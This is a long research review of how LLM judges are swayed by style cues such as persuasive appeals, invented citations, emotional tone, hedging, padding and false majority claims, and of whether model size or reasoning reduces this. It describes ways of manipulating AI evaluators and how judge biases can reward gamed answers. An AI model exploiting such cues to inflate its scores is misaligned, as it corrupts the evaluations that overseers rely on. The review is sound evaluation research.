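Hwang and colleagues concluded that larger models are not significantly less vulnerable to persuasion. They based this on how many of each judge's 42 results (seven appeals on each of six sets of problems) were score increases, and on the average size of those increases. The average leaves out every case in which the score fell.

Leaving out the cases where a judge's score fell changes which model looks more susceptible. Qwen2.5-72B's score fell in 12 of the 42 cases, and Qwen2.5-14B's fell in only two. Without those cases, the average increase is 2.0% for the larger model and 1.6% for the smaller one. With them counted as negative values, the averages are 1.1% and 1.5%.

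Rises and falls cancel out in a signed average, so the table also gives the average size of the change, regardless of direction.

| Judge | Average change, with sign | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1 billion | +2.6% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | +1.3% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | +3.1% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | +1.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | +1.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | −1.2% | 2.8% |
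| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | +0.3% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o | −0.7% | 2.1% |

Hwang and colleagues' claim that size doesn't help looks too strong. In the Qwen series, persuasive appeals shifted the scores given by the three smallest models about twice as much as those given by the two largest. In the Llama pair, they shifted the larger model's scores less than half as much as the smaller model's. Hwang and colleagues cite this pair as evidence because the larger model raised its scores in more cases (25 against 18). But the smaller model had fewer increases only because it so often lowered its scores, in one case by 13%.

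Size doesn't keep helping, though. The 72-billion Qwen model was no steadier than the 14-billion one, and GPT-4o moved slightly more than GPT-4o mini. (OpenAI has not published the sizes of those two.)

The consistency appeal raised scores most for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model (by 5.3% to 10.0%), less for the 72-billion model, and least for the 14-billion model. Its effect therefore did not rise or fall steadily with size, and a comparison of only the two larger models would misleadingly suggest that larger models are easier to persuade.

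### Marking persuasion down

GPT-4o gave the wrong solutions lower scores than most judges did, and it marked them down by a further 2.6% to 6.5% when they claimed majority support. This drop is as much a sign of style susceptibility as a rise would be, because the maths is the same with or without the claim. Hwang and colleagues suggest that an ideal judge might detect and penalise attempts at manipulation, and a penalty would have the benefit of discouraging them.

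All the solutions in this experiment were wrong, so a harsher score always looks like an improvement. The experiment doesn't show whether a correct solution would lose marks too, which is what matters in practice.

A more recent experiment put cues on good answers as well as bad ones. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff reran most of Ye and colleagues' 2024 tests, using two judges from 2024 and five from 2026. In one test, they added an invented citation to either the better or the worse answer. The table shows how often each judge picked the better answer.

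| Judge | No citation | Citation on the worse answer | Citation on the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 47% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 75% | 48% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59% | 94% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71% | 90% | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67% | 88% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67% | 89% | 30% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo favored answers with the citations, while every later judge marked them down. GPT-6.1 Sol mostly avoided whichever answer had the citation, so it would score 94% on a benchmark that put citations only on worse answers, and would seem almost impossible to fool. The same habit could partly explain the low flip rates Zhou and colleagues found for strong judges, including on assertive, flattering and emotional wording.

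It's less clear that marking answers down for these citations is a mistake. They were all fake, and some were absurd, such as a made-up Nelson Mandela quotation added to an answer about young birds leaving the nest. An invented source is a defect, so a judge that recognises one has reason to lower the answer's score. Lukassen and colleagues point out that only a test with genuine citations could show whether the newer judges are being unfair.

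The same experiment gave clearer results for padding, and it provides recent evidence on length that earlier comparisons lack. The judges had instructions to ignore length. When the better answer was padded, GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy fell from 94% to 75%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose from 86% to 95%. All five judges from 2026 lost accuracy in this test, so the old preference for long answers has become a milder dislike of padded ones.

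Other cues have lost most of their effect. A claim that most people preferred the worse answer changed 15% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts, beyond those that changed on a plain rerun, compared with 3% for GPT-4o and between 1% and 6% for the judges from 2026.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, also found that judges tend to mark answers down for such cues when scoring them one at a time. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three small models trained as judges. Adding an incorrect or irrelevant reference to an authority cut GPT-4o's average score from 9.12 to 3.94 out of ten, while adding length cut it only to 8.78. Gao and colleagues call this robustness, but the answers were meant to be correct apart from the reference. The size of the drop is also puzzling, because they had kept only altered answers that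 a GPT-4o judge had scored at 9 or more.

### Emotional tone

Newer judges react more strongly to emotional tone than older ones. Lukassen and colleagues tested judges on maths and science answers that GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. Not counting verdicts that would change on a rerun anyway, the tone changed 17 of every 100 verdicts from GPT-3.5 Turbo, 30 from GPT-4o and 38 from GPT-6.1 Sol. For the other judges from 2026, the figure was between 29 and 35.

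Nearly all the changes occurred when the better answer had the emotional tone. In those cases, GPT-6.1 Sol picked the better answer only 18% of the time, down from 94%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 97% to 42%. A cheerful tone had the smallest effect. The typical judge from 2026 kept 56% of its verdicts when the better answer sounded cheerful, but only 20% when it sounded angry.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the least accurate judge, changed its verdicts least. A fixed preference combined with better judgment can't explain this pattern, because the most accurate judges would then have changed theirs least.

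Yet the newer judges may have had good reasons to change their verdicts. Both answers in each pair reached the right result, and the better one was supposed to be better only in clarity and coherence. Rewriting a maths explanation in a frightened voice could easily make it less clear, and a judge good enough to notice this would be right to switch. Some rewrites flipped almost every judge's verdict and others almost none, and the choice of item accounted for 90% of the variation in whether a verdict flipped. Without human judgments of the same answers, we cannot tell how much of the effect comes from tone itself.

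In the only comparison between a less capable and a more capable model of the same generation, however, the more capable model was less swayed. The tone changed 35 of every 100 verdicts from Claude Haiku 5.5 and 29 from the more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5, a difference larger than chance would explain. Using a bigger model may help within a generation, even if newer generations react more to tone. But Anthropic hasn't published the sizes of these models, and their training may also differ.

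### Hedging and confidence

The clearest benefit from size appears in a test of hedging. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, added phrases of doubt or certainty to answers without changing their content. In one task, a judge was given a reference answer and marked another answer as correct or incorrect. In the other, it chose between a right answer and a wrong one. The table gives the flip rates when only the right answer was hedged.

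| Judge | Marking one answer against a reference | Choosing between two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 50% | 40% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 4% | 19% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8% | 25% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 6% |

The smaller Llama model rejected half of the correct answers it had previously accepted, even though it could check them against the reference. The larger model, from the same series, rejected 4%. This is a much bigger improvement than any in the maths experiment.

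GPT-4o, the exception, was the steadiest judge when it compared two answers, but it often rejected a hedged answer when it marked that answer alone. In some of the hedges, the writer claims to be unable to give a definitive answer and then gives one. GPT-4o may have taken these words literally and treated the answers as refusals, but Lee and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Expressions of certainty didn't help an answer much, and often hurt it. When the wrong answer sounded certain and the right one was plain, all five judges picked the right one slightly more often than when both were plain. Human annotators hardly reacted to confident or hedged phrasing. They were 87.3% accurate on plain answers, 87.3% on confident ones and 87.0% on hedged ones.

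Even the larger Llama model was easily swayed when the right choice was less clear. When judging ordinary answers, it preferred GPT-4o's to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time. That fell to 22.8% after Lee and colleagues added hedging to GPT-4o's answers. A developer who used this judge to train models would teach them to hide uncertainty.

Judges also penalise hedging in job interviews. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) wrote confident and hedged versions of answers to 100 interview questions and had seven models score them. All seven scored the hedged versions lower, with an average of 2.61 out of five, compared with 3.28 for the confident versions. The size of the drop varied between models, but the study wasn't designed to isolate the effect of model size. The penalty matters because women hedge slightly more than men in interviews,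 according to research the paper cites.

The instructions given to a judge may matter as much as the choice of model. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes a test in which one of two answers was made more assertive. This shifted outcomes towards the assertive answer by 8 to 14 percentage points under one prompting method and by at most 2 points under another. The methods ranked in the same order for every model.

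### Does understanding rhetoric make a judge easier to persuade?

Hwang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be more open to persuasion because they understand it better, but their results support a narrower version of this idea. The table shows the average change in score for four of the appeals, with each smaller model next to a larger one from the same series.

| Appeal | Qwen2.5, 14 to 72 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 to 70 billion | GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o |
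|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | +2.4% to +4.0% | −1.2% to +1.4% | +0.2% to +1.7% |
| Reciprocity | +2.1% to +2.6% | −1.1% to +1.1% | +0.5% to +1.6% |
| Majority | +1.4% to −0.4% | −0.4% to −1.3% | −2.7% to −4.5% |
| Pity | +0.8% to −1.7% | +2.4% to +0.5% | +0.3% to −1.8% |

In all three pairs, the stronger model was more generous than the weaker one after appeals to consistency and reciprocity, and harsher after appeals to popularity and pity. The stronger models seem to distinguish more sharply between appeals. If better comprehension simply made judges easier to persuade, the stronger models should have been more generous after all four of these appeals. The other three appeals show no common pattern.

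Some of these distinctions are sensible. Popular support is no evidence that a proof is correct. The pleas for sympathy also include an admission that the solution may have flaws, so a judge that takes them into account is using relevant information. Giving extra marks for a claim that the judge approved of similar work before is harder to defend, because the judge can't check it, though such a claim looks more like a reason than a plea does.

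This reading rests on small differences from a single experiment, and the smaller Qwen models don't fit it well. The 7-billion-parameter model responded about twice as strongly to the consistency appeal as the 72-billion one, although it is presumably worse at interpreting rhetoric.

Studies of conversation mostly contradict the idea that understanding makes models easier to persuade. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), seven models tried to change one another's answers, and the weaker model was easier to persuade in almost every pairing. Of the six models in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), the smallest, Llama 3.2-3B, was extremely compliant, and 82.5% of its belief changes came at the first attempt to persuade it. GPT-4o mini was the most resistant.

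But defending an answer in conversation is a different task from judging someone else's. Suttle and Lillis had models decide legal disputes and found that how persuadable a model seemed depended on whether one advocate or two competing advocates argued the case. They chose cases on which appeal judges had disagreed, because a competent judge should get an easy question right whatever the advocates say. Most maths problems are easy in this sense, at least for a judge that works through them.

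The judges in the maths experiment couldn't write out their reasoning because the prompt allowed only a number, so Hwang and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-14B to write a chain of thought before scoring. This tended to increase the effect of persuasion, because the model's justification often included the persuasive language. An explicit instruction to ignore persuasion worked somewhat better, weakening the effect of appeals to consistency and pity but not of those to identity and reciprocity.

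The test used one model and one set of 100 problems, so it provides little evidence about reasoning in general. Its result contrasts with Soumik's finding that step-by-step analysis reduced two judges' preference for Markdown. The results may differ because a judge can repeat a persuasive claim as a reason for its score but can't do that with a bold heading.

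## Does reasoning before scoring make the same model harder to sway?

Kimi K2 performs on par with the reasoning judges on JudgeBiasBench, so it remains unclear whether reasoning itself helps. Three studies test this with matched pairs, and their results seem to conflict. One found that reasoning made a judge more resistant to every cue, another found that it made judges fall for length and detail more often, and the third found that reasoning models were badly swayed by false claims of popularity.

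### Switching reasoning on and off

Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, can either reason before it answers or answer directly. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested it both ways. The two judges had the same parameters, the same training and the same prompt, which makes this the cleanest of the three designs. (The sampling settings differed slightly, because Alibaba recommends different ones for each mode.)

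They drew 1,000 items from RewardBench, a standard test in which each question has a better and a worse answer. To test length, they had another model pad the worse answer. For most of the other cues, they added a sentence to the prompt, such as a claim that 90% of people preferred one assistant, that the assistant was ChatGPT or a human expert, that it belonged to a demographic group, or that it volunteered at an animal shelter. The table shows how often the judge kept its verdict.

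| Change | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers swapped | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Claim of majority support | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Assistant named | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Demographic group given | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Irrelevant sentence | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Worse answer padded | 73.9% | 83.5% |

Every average rose when the model reasoned. In the two chat categories, naming the assistant changed slightly more verdicts with reasoning than without, but the difference was at most two points and could be chance.

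Much of the improvement seems to come from steadier verdicts in general rather than resistance to particular cues. Jayarao and colleagues don't report how often verdicts change when the same prompt is rerun, but the sentence about the animal shelter is a rough substitute, since it gives the judge no reason to prefer either answer. That sentence changed 10.8% of verdicts without reasoning and 6.2% with it, while the majority claim changed 13.5% and 8.2%. The extra effect of the majority claim was therefore nearly the same in both cases, at 2.6 points without reasoning and 2.0 points with it.

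The evidence for reasoning is stronger on length. On the harder chat questions, padding the worse answer changed 40.6% of verdicts without reasoning and 28.1% with it. Subtracting the effect of the irrelevant sentence leaves about 25 and 17 points, a reduction of roughly a third. The subtraction is only approximate because the padding test used a different selection of pairs, restricted to those with verifiable answers. Even with reasoning, the judge was still easy to sway with padding.

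Reasoning also raised the judge's accuracy, from 60.1% to 78.8% on the harder chat questions and from 77.1% to 96.1% on maths and coding problems. On the harder chat questions, it corrected 22.5% of the verdicts and turned 4.0% from right to wrong. Better judgment alone would make the verdicts more consistent, so the greater consistency doesn't prove that the judge's preference for length shrank.

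Reasoning can partly make up for a model's smaller size. With reasoning, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was as accurate on the harder chat questions as the 4-billion one without it, and clearly more accurate on maths and code (86.9% against 77.1%). But on the harder chat questions, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below the 50% expected from guessing, with or without reasoning. Jayarao and colleagues ran the cue tests only on the 4-billion model, so their results can't show whether reasoning protects a larger judge more or less.

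### Separately trained pairs

*Reasoning Model Is Superior LLM-Judge, Yet Suffers from Biases* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared four ordinary models with reasoning models from the same base model or series. Any difference could also come from the reasoning models' extra training.

The two tests of bias gave opposite results. In BiasBench, the wrong answer appeals to a known weakness of AI judges. For example, it may be longer than the right answer, include many specific details, or continue the text in the prompt instead of doing what the prompt asks. In LLMBar, the wrong answer looks good but doesn't follow the instruction. The table gives each judge's accuracy.

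| Ordinary and reasoning model | BiasBench, ordinary | BiasBench, reasoning | LLMBar, ordinary | LLMBar, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 81.25% | 65.00% | 76.5% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 82.50% | 67.50% | 67.7% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, Instruct and Thinking | 81.25% | 77.50% | 59.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, Instruct and Thinking | 80.00% | 75.00% | 64.6% | 77.6% |

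The percentages for BiasBench's six categories fit a total of only 80 items, which makes each item worth 1.25 points. The reasoning models therefore got 13, 12, 3 and 4 fewer items right than their partners. The drops of 13 and 12 are probably real. Even in a test that ignores that both judges saw the same items, chance would produce differences that large only about one time in 50 and one time in 35, respectively. Chance could easily produce the drops of 3 and 4.

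LLMBar has about four times as many items, and three of the four gains on it are far too large to be due to chance. The exception is the DeepSeek pair, where R1 got only eight more items right than V3.

On BiasBench, R1 scored lower than V3 in three categories and the same in the other three. R1 got 10 of the 17 length items right to V3's 15, 10 of the 14 specific-detail items to V3's 13, and 5 of the 12 items on continuing the text to V3's 10. QwQ got three fewer items right than Qwen2.5-32B in each of those three categories, and three fewer in the rest combined. Only length and detail count as style here, because continuing a text instead of following the instruction is a fault of substance. On those 31 style items, V3 got 28 right and R1 got 20, while Qwen2.5-32B got 26 and QwQ got 20.

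BiasBench has no versions of its items without the tempting feature, so its scores can't show whether a judge overvalues length or misjudges the substance. Misjudging the substance is an unlikely explanation for QwQ's result, because QwQ beat its partner on both general accuracy tests that Huang and colleagues used, by 19 points on one. The explanation for R1's result is less clear. R1 did slightly better than V3 on RewardBench but nearly four points worse on JudgeBench, the other general test, where it had trouble with knowledge questions.

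Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning judges are significantly susceptible to superficial quality. This fits R1 and QwQ, but there is too little evidence to say whether reasoning hurt at all in the two newer Qwen3 pairs. Those pairs are the most closely related to the model that became steadier in the on-off experiment. The two studies therefore conflict mostly about two early reasoning models.

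### False claims of majority support

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, also compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1, and Llama 3.3 70B with R1-70B, a version of that Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason like R1. They took 100 pairs of answers from each of four preference datasets and added a line claiming that 90% of people thought the wrong answer was better. Their example prompt asks for a single letter, so an ordinary model would write no reasoning. The table shows accuracy before and after the claim was added, averaged over three runs.

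| Dataset | Llama 3.3 | R1-70B | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerton | 75% to 19% | 73% to 29% | 70% to 25% | 73% to 37% |
| Orca | 67% to 35% | 70% to 35% | 78% to 42% | 71% to 54% |
| Python | 85% to 55% | 65% to 53% | 75% to 45% | 74% to 58% |
| Truthy | 68% to 40% | 62% to 42% | 62% to 43% | 63% to 50% |

In seven of the eight comparisons by Wang, Lou and colleagues, the reasoning model lost less accuracy than its non-reasoning counterpart, although they write that reasoning models "tend to be more vulnerable" to such claims. The exception was R1-70B, which lost 35 points on the Orca set while Llama 3.3 lost 32. On average, R1 lost 20.5 points and V3 lost 32.5, while R1-70B lost 27.8 and Llama 3.3 lost 36.5.

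Perhaps they were comparing with GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering and lost only 7.3 points on average. But the study includes no reasoning counterpart to GPT-4o, so its small loss is better evidence of how much non-reasoning models differ from one another than of the effect of reasoning.

R1's advantage over V3 is more convincing than R1-70B's over Llama. After the false claim, R1 was still 7 to 13 points more accurate than V3 on every dataset. R1-70B was about as accurate as Llama on two of the four datasets and slightly less accurate on the Python set. Its accuracy fell only a little on the Python set, partly because it had started 20 points lower.

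Even so, R1 did worse than chance on the Emerton set when the claim was present. Reasoning reduced the damage but did not come close to eliminating it. Tests by Lukassen and colleagues showed that newer judges respond much less to the same trick, presumably because of more than one change in their training.

With a short instruction, V3 was more accurate after the false claim than R1 was with reasoning alone. On the Truthy set, telling V3 to judge independently, check claims of authority and ignore irrelevant details raised its accuracy after the claim from 43% to 72%. R1 scored 50% without the instruction and 68% with it. V3's 72% is also higher than its accuracy before the claim was added, so the instructed model may have started to count popularity against an answer, which helps only when the popular answer is wrong.

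Wang, Lou and colleagues also asked the judges to check their own reasoning for bias, without saying which bias. They expected this to help reasoning models most. On the Truthy set, it raised R1's accuracy by 7 points and R1-70B's by 17, while among the non-reasoning models Llama 3.3 gained 21 points and V3 gained nothing. On chemistry questions, V3 gained slightly more than R1. A general request for reflection evidently helps some judges, but whether a judge is a reasoning model is a poor predictor of whether it will benefit.

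### Appeals to authority

Fake authority produced more mixed results. Wang, Lou and colleagues attached an invented citation to the wrong answer in four preference datasets. On average, V3 and Llama 3.3 each lost less than a point of accuracy, while R1 and R1-70B gained about three points. R1's accuracy on the Emerton set rose from 68% to 81%.

R1 changed 21% of its verdicts on that set when the fake citation was added, compared with 11% for V3, so the jump isn't evidence of steadiness. Most of the changes went against the cited answer. Because the citation was always attached to the wrong answer, this could reflect either good judgment or a tendency to mark down any answer with a citation.

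The factual questions were multiple choice with ten options each, and the added line said that an eminent professor endorsed a wrong option. The endorsement substantially lowered accuracy on these questions, and the table shows how many percentage points each model lost.

| Subject | Llama 3.3 | R1-70B | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 12 | 19 | 27 | 3 |
| Chemistry | 20 | 2 | 31 | 13 |
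| History | 17 | 32 | 18 | 17 |
| Psychology | 6 | 26 | 12 | 12 |

R1 was much more robust than V3 in maths and chemistry, but no more robust in history and psychology. One would expect this if reasoning protects a judge by letting it work out the answer. A model can solve a maths problem and find that the professor is wrong, but thinking for longer about the emancipation of the Russian serfs won't supply a missing fact. Wang, Lou and colleagues summarise a trace of this second kind of thinking, in which R1 found evidence against the professor's answer, questioned that evidence, and then chose the professor's answer without much confidence.

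R1-70B is an exception to the pattern, since it lost more than Llama 3.3 in three of the four subjects. Majority claims also changed more of its answers to factual questions than Llama's. In maths, R1-70B kept 48% of its answers and Llama kept 64%, while R1 kept 82% and V3 kept 76%. Imitating a stronger model's reasoning may not give a model the same ability to check answers. R1-70B's accuracy in maths was well below R1's in every test.

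Its results are also very noisy. On the maths questions with no cue, R1-70B scored 37% in the majority experiment and 57% in the authority experiment. V3's accuracy on the Emerton set similarly went from 70% to 54%. Either the models vary a lot between runs or the experiments used different questions, and either way differences of a few points mean little. The published figures probably also contain an error. In the majority experiment, each reasoning model's history results are identical to its psychology results, although R1 scored about 13 points lower in history than in psychology in the authority experiment.

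### Checking answers and ticking off criteria

Reasoning seems to help most when the judge has something to check. A wrong answer in LLMBar breaks an instruction, and a judge can catch this by comparing the two. A judge can also check for arithmetic mistakes and bugs. Jayarao and colleagues restricted their padding test to pairs with errors of this kind, which may partly explain why reasoning helped there.

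*Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) reaches a similar view from a close reading of individual cases. Reasoning improved verdicts that required explicit checking, as in maths and code, and made little difference where the right choice was obvious. It sometimes made verdicts worse by bringing in irrelevant considerations. These cases were selected, so they illustrate the pattern but don't show how common it is.

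That last kind of failure could explain R1 and QwQ's results on BiasBench. Huang and colleagues observe that reasoning judges often work through a list of metrics, and that an answer built to do well on those metrics can score too high. Suppose a judge scores two answers on accuracy, completeness, detail and clarity, each out of five. A short, correct answer gets 5, 3, 2 and 5, a total of 15. A long answer with a serious mistake gets 3, 5, 5 and 4, a total of 17, and wins. Each score is defensible, but completeness and detail both reward length, and together they outweigh accuracy. A judge that went by its overall impression might have made the same mistake, but it would not have counted length twice.

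A distinction between facts and taste can't be the whole explanation. The BiasBench items have right answers that R1 could check. On the preference datasets, reasoning reduced the effect of majority claims even though many of those pairs are matters of taste. Reasoning also helped with cues that had nothing to do with quality. In one test, Wang, Lou and colleagues added a remark that one of the answers "will go hiking this weekend". When the remark was about the right answer, V3 lost 30 points of accuracy on the Emerton set and R1 lost 12. Llama 3.3 lost 20 and R1-70B lost 4. The Orca set showed the same pattern.

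Reasoning may help less when a cue looks like a valid reason for a higher score. A judge that thinks about a hiking trip can see that it is irrelevant. Length and detail are harder to dismiss because they often make an answer better. A judge can also use a persuasive claim in its written justification, as Qwen2.5-14B did when Hwang and colleagues asked it to reason before grading.

A claim about popularity can affect the reasoning in the same way. Wang, Lou and colleagues summarize how R1 and R1-70B compared two answers about a fictional captain's love of music and romance. The reasoning starts with the observation that both answers contain the same facts. It then considers the claim that 90% of people prefer answer A and infers that something must be missing. On a second look, it finds that A offers more context and seems better supported, and concludes that A is better. The standard for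 a good answer changed halfway through, after the claim had made A look like the likely winner.

### Setting the criteria first

If the criteria are the problem, setting them in advance should help. Huang and colleagues tested this with a prompt they call PlanJudge. The model first writes an evaluation plan from the question and a description of the task type, without seeing the answers. It then follows the plan to compare the answers. In another version, the plan also draws on guidance the researchers wrote for each type of problem. The table gives accuracy on BiasBench.

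| Judge | No plan | Its own plan | Plan with the researchers' guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.25% | 81.25% | 98.75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.00% | 81.25% | 97.50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.50% | 75.00% | 93.59% |
| QwQ-32B | 67.50% | 83.75% | 95.00% |

Changing the prompt raised R1's score from 65.0% to 97.5% without any retraining. R1 must already have been able to tell the right answers from the wrong ones, so its low score came from how it weighed what it saw.

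The smaller gain from R1's own plan is better evidence for this, because the researchers' guidance may have given the judge hints about the right answers. Their published guidance for RewardBench describes what the better and worse answers in each category usually look like. For ordinary chat, it describes the worse answer as typically brief. If their guidance for BiasBench was similar, they warned the judge which bias to expect, which no one can do in normal use.

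When R1 wrote its own plan, it got 13 more items right, which closed its gap with V3. QwQ also caught up with its partner. The ordinary models gained nothing from writing their own plans, and Qwen2.5-32B got six more items wrong. The prompt for carrying out the plan also tells the judge not to let length influence it. But the ordinary models received the same instruction and didn't improve, so the instruction alone is unlikely to explain the gains.

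Another result from Huang and colleagues fits this account. They collected pairs in which people had rated one answer better overall but the other better on a single quality, such as helpfulness or coherence. A judge that chose the better answer overall should switch when told to consider only that quality. All four reasoning models switched more reliably than their non-reasoning partners. R1 switched in 95.2% of cases and V3 in 87.8%. Reasoning judges follow the criteria they are given more closely, which helps if the criteria are good. R1 and QwQ gave too much credit to length and detail when they chose their own criteria as they went.

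Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found a similar benefit from setting the criteria in advance. They use "situational preference" to mean applying different criteria to different pairs of answers. When a judge wrote one set of criteria for each question and used it for every pair, the share of pairs where the order of the answers changed its verdict fell by 16.1%. Contradictions in its overall ranking, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, fell by 11.0%.

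### Taking the explanation away

Feng and colleagues built the SAGE benchmark to measure a judge's consistency without human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares every pair of answers in both orders. In the easy set, the six answers come from models of very different ability. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so they are much closer in quality. The main measure is the share of pairs on which the judge contradicts itself when the order changes. This measure combines sensitivity to order with random variation and doesn't test any other style cue.

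The 13 judges normally explained their reasoning before giving a verdict. Feng and colleagues ran the benchmark again with a prompt that allowed only the verdict. Ten of the 13 became less consistent on the easy set. Results were mixed on the hard set, and the table shows how often nine of the judges contradicted themselves on it.

| Judge | With an explanation | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 41.3% | 64.9% |
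| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 46.4% | 55.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.8% | 38.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46.0% | 41.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.7% | 34.9% |

Feng and colleagues interpret this to mean that weak judges need to explain their judgments but strong ones don't. That is roughly right, with some exceptions. GPT-4o mini is one of the weaker models on the list, yet it became much more consistent without an explanation. Qwen3-4B hardly changed, although the larger Qwen3-30B became far less consistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model, so it may still think before replying even when the prompt forbids an explanation in the reply.

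The maths questions show more clearly when an explanation helps. On the easy set, 12 of the 13 judges were more consistent on maths when they explained themselves, but on the hard set only four were. Answers from models of very different ability will often reach different results, and working through them shows which is right. Six answers from the same capable model will often agree, so a judge that has to write a comparison may have to find some lesser difference. The explanation might well make the judge less consistent in that case, because the difference it finds can change with the order of the answers. This is speculation, but it would also explain why DeepSeek-V3's self-contradictions on the hard maths questions fell from 49.0% to 27.7% when it gave only a verdict.

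Writing an explanation before scoring can also discard useful information about how sure a judge is. A model that is about to give a score assigns a probability to each possible number, and the average of those numbers, weighted by their probabilities, is often a better score than the single most likely one. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that, with this average, scoring was more accurate without a chain of thought in 30 of 40 cases. Once a model has written out one line of reasoning, its probabilities tend to concentrate on the score that the reasoning supports.

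The effect of reasoning also depends on the scoring format. In the same work, smaller judges relied heavily on chain of thought when choosing between two answers. Without it, the accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained specifically as a judge, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench. The same model reached 81.6% without any reasoning when it scored the answers one at a time. These results measure accuracy, so they don't directly show how reasoning affects susceptibility to style, but they are a reason not to assume that a judge always does better when it reasons first.

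### Judges trained to reason

Developers can also train a model specifically to reason about comparisons, as they did with JudgeLRM, a series of judges built from Qwen2.5 models through reinforcement learning. On SAGE's hard set, the 7-billion-parameter version gave contradictory verdicts on 64.3% of pairs, compared with 81.5% for the model it started from. The 3-billion version got worse, rising from 68.7% to 75.7%. Feng and colleagues suggest that the larger model could use reasoning to overcome noise in the training data, while the smaller one learned the data's flaws. Two models are not enough to confirm this, though it fits the finding that the smallest Qwen3 model gained little from reasoning on the harder chat questions.

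The larger JudgeLRM model's self-contradictions fell by about 40% on maths and safety questions, but by only about 10% in the other three categories. The maths result is easy to understand, because checking should help most there.

M-Prometheus, another series built on the same two Qwen2.5 models, was trained on 480,000 examples of assessments and comparisons. Its 3-billion-parameter version contradicted itself on 49.0% of the hard pairs and its 7-billion-parameter version on 52.8%, both well below the rates for the corresponding JudgeLRM models, which were trained to reason. The two series differ in training data as well as training method, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. It is consistent with the evidence from reward models that a judge's training data can matter more than its size.

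Judges can also be trained to plan. In *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a judge called EvalPlanner to write an evaluation plan, follow it and then give a verdict. The model generated many plans and attempts to follow them, and learned from the ones that led to better verdicts. It set a record on RewardBench among judges that write out their reasoning, with less training data than its rivals. Unlike with PlanJudge, the model learns which plans work, so no one has to write guidance for each type of question. But its plans can only be as good as the verdicts used to select them, so if those verdicts favour longer answers, the training will favour plans that do the same.

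Reasoning for longer helps less. Feng and colleagues ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at its low, medium and high reasoning settings, and its consistency improved as the effort rose. They describe the gain as minor, and it was smaller than the gain from fixing the criteria for each question in advance. A judge that overvalues detail can use the extra reasoning to find more details to reward, so better instructions about what to consider are likely to help more.

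## Are judges swayed by text that looks like reasoning?

Many of the answers that AI judges assess now contain reasoning of their own, including working, second thoughts and remarks about checking. Sound working is evidence that an answer is right, since a judge that follows a proof and finds no gap has good reason to accept the result. A remark such as "let me double-check that" is only a style cue, because a writer can include it without checking anything, whether the answer is right or wrong.

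Judges trained on reasoning text might give the word "wait" too much credit. In a reasoning model's chain of thought, "wait" presumably often comes just before a correction, so the text after it tends to be more reliable than the text before it. That pattern is useful when one writer is revising an answer, but it doesn't indicate which of two separate answers is better.

### A pause between two answers

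Wang, Lou and colleagues came across this problem while testing whether judges prefer the first or the second answer. They placed the right answer first, then second, and compared the judges' accuracy. The table covers two of their four preference datasets.

| Judge | Emerton, right answer first | Emerton, right answer second | Orca, right answer first | Orca, right answer second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
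| GPT-4o | 84% | 70% | 73% | 69% |
| Llama 3.3 | 90% | 65% | 76% | 73% |
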